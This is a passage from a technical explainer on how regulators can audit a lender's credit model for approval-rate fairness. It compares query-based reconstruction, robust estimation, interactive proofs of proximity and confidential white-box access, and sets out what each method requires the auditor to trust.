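| Auditor | Error with honest answers | Error with falsified answers |
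|---|---|---|
| ReconAudit | 0 | 0.074 |
| Robust k-ALeBi | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The owner concealed the gap from ReconAudit in a fifth of the runs, but never from robust k-ALeBi. When the owner answered honestly, reconstruction was exact.

The comparison is unfair to ReconAudit, which discards the true model after a single false answer. An auditor could give it the same protection by repeating queries on similar applicants, or could use a noise-tolerant method such as A². At this level of corruption, the published formula also requires at least 377 similar pairs for each query, but the experiment's neighbourhoods contained only 256. The reported average of 41 corruptions implies only about 100 answers in total. The experiment must therefore have used fewer repetitions than the guarantee requires.

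The guarantee also assumes that the chance of a false response is below one half for every query, regardless of earlier queries and responses. A lender violates this assumption if it consistently lies about one kind of applicant or uses a fairer model to answer every query.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party (the prover) makes a claim, and a weaker party (the verifier) tests it by asking questions. An honest prover should usually convince the verifier, and a dishonest one should usually fail, however much computing power it has. In an audit, the model's owner is the prover.

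Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* whether checking a model can take less data than learning one. Suppose a company claims that its model predicts repayment almost as well as any model in its class could. Measuring the model's error is easy, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the class's VC dimension d. The hard part is showing that no other model in the class does much better.

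The prover can supply evidence for this. Suppose the class consists of score thresholds, and the prover points to two sets of people: a first set with low scores who repaid, and a second set with higher scores who defaulted. If each set makes up 10% of the population, every threshold gets at least 10% of people wrong, because a threshold that approves anyone in the first set also approves everyone in the second. The verifier only has to confirm the sizes of the two sets.

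For a class made of d such thresholds side by side, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues prove that the verifier needs only about √d samples, while learning needs on the order of d. They also construct a class for which verification takes about as many samples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends the approach to further classes of yes/no functions.

An owner could spare the auditor a reconstruction by handing over a simple surrogate. The auditor would then only have to measure the surrogate's fidelity on random applicants, which takes a few hundred or a few thousand queries however complicated the model is. But the auditor would still have a copy.

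### Checking a claimed rate

An audit of the demographic parity gap doesn't need a surrogate, only a reliable number. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, designed protocols for claims such as "the model approves 62% of applicants". Two limits define what the auditor must do. If the claim is off by at most ε_c, the auditor must accept it with probability at least 2/3. If it is off by more than ε_f, the auditor must reject it with probability at least 2/3. (Repeating the protocol makes mistakes rarer.) Between the two limits, either outcome is allowed. The width of this zone is the tolerance gap:

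g = ε_f − ε_c

The auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations of the model, and the owner needs on the order of 1/g². With limits of 0.01 and 0.03, the gap g is 0.02, so the auditor needs 50 evaluations and the owner 2,500, before constant factors. Halving g doubles the auditor's number and quadruples the owner's. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations, and that the two parties together need at least on the order of 1/g².

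In a simple version for the lending case, the auditor checks a small share of the lender's answers instead of running the model on every applicant selected. The auditor picks 9,223 random applicants from each group, enough to estimate the gap to within 0.02, and the lender returns all 18,446 decisions. To shift the sample's gap by another 0.02, the lender would have to falsify at least 185 answers, or 1%. If it did, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer by running the model on 299 of these applicants, chosen at random.

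This reduces the number of evaluations the auditor needs, but it discloses every decision in the sample. Binary splitting, which Couteau and colleagues use in one of their protocols, discloses less. The lender first states only how many applicants in each group it approved. The auditor picks a group, and the lender splits its total into totals for two halves. The auditor picks one half at random, and they repeat the split until one applicant is left, whose decision the auditor checks. The totals must add up at every step, so a lender that has inflated a total must also give false answers about some individual applicants. Repeating this process 299 times gives the auditor the same 95% chance of detecting the false gap but reveals only about 600 individual decisions, along with many subtotals. Couteau and colleagues introduced the method for a different purpose, which was to handle cases where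 the two sides may evaluate the same output differently.

The auditor must still collect order 1/g² records from the real population, though it evaluates only a few. Couteau and colleagues prove that no interaction with the owner can avoid this in general. If both sides use a public program to generate artificial applicants, the auditor needs to generate only order 1/g of them. A public lottery draw can determine the sample after the lender has committed to its model. The lender then evaluates the sample once, and any number of auditors can check its claims.

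But the result then holds only for the artificial applicants. If the probability of any event differs by at most 0.01 between the artificial and real populations, an overall approval rate can be off by at most 0.01. For a group that makes up 10% of the artificial applicants, Couteau and colleagues bound the error in the group's approval rate at 0.22, which is too loose for most fairness audits.

Sometimes the owner and the auditor honestly disagree about an answer, for example when people judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The protocol still works if g is more than twice the average disagreement, but it takes more evaluations. With g = 0.02 and an average disagreement of 0.005, both sides need about four times as many evaluations.

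All these protocols assume that the auditor can evaluate the real model without going through the owner. If the lender controls all access to its model, it also answers the 299 checks and can repeat its lies. An interactive proof is therefore most useful when the auditor has trustworthy access but each evaluation is expensive, such as when experts have to label the outputs.

### Giving the auditor the model under confidentiality

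The lender could also give the auditor the model itself, known as white-box access, in return for a promise of secrecy. The auditor can then run the model without query limits, and the lender never sees which applicants the auditor tested. The auditor may also find things that queries can't reveal, such as some hidden backdoors. Cen and Alur suggest adding some white-box or partial access because queries also can't show whether developers followed good practice. They think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system.

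Each method requires a different kind of trust:

| Method | What the auditor obtains | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | a copy of the decision rule | the answers and the hypothesis class |
| Direct estimation | a sample of individual decisions | the answers |
| k-ALeBi | differences between decisions, many of which reveal both | the answers, the class of probes and the way of forming pairs |
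| Robust k-ALeBi | the same, for many more pairs | that most answers about similar pairs are true, plus the class and the pairing |
| Interactive proof | totals and some individual decisions | its own access to the real model, and any generator of artificial applicants |
| White-box access | the whole model | that this is the model in use |

The auditor can partly check the last assumption by comparing the file with the live service. If the two agree on 299 random applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that they agree on at least 99% of applicants. A lender that recognises these queries could still answer them with the model it handed over.

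White-box access requires the most trust from the lender. The lender can limit the risk by letting the auditor work only on the lender's premises, on a computer without an internet connection. But the auditor then has to trust that computer, since a dishonest lender could alter the results.

If the lender cooperates, white-box access is usually better for both sides than exact reconstruction. Reconstruction would give the auditor the same decision rule, but with far more queries and less certainty that the copy is right. When the regulator needs only the gap in approval rates, the lender has good reason to offer less than the whole model. An independent party could run the model on the auditor's sample and release only the two approval rates. The auditor would get the same direct estimate without seeing individual decisions, but both sides would have to trust the independent party.
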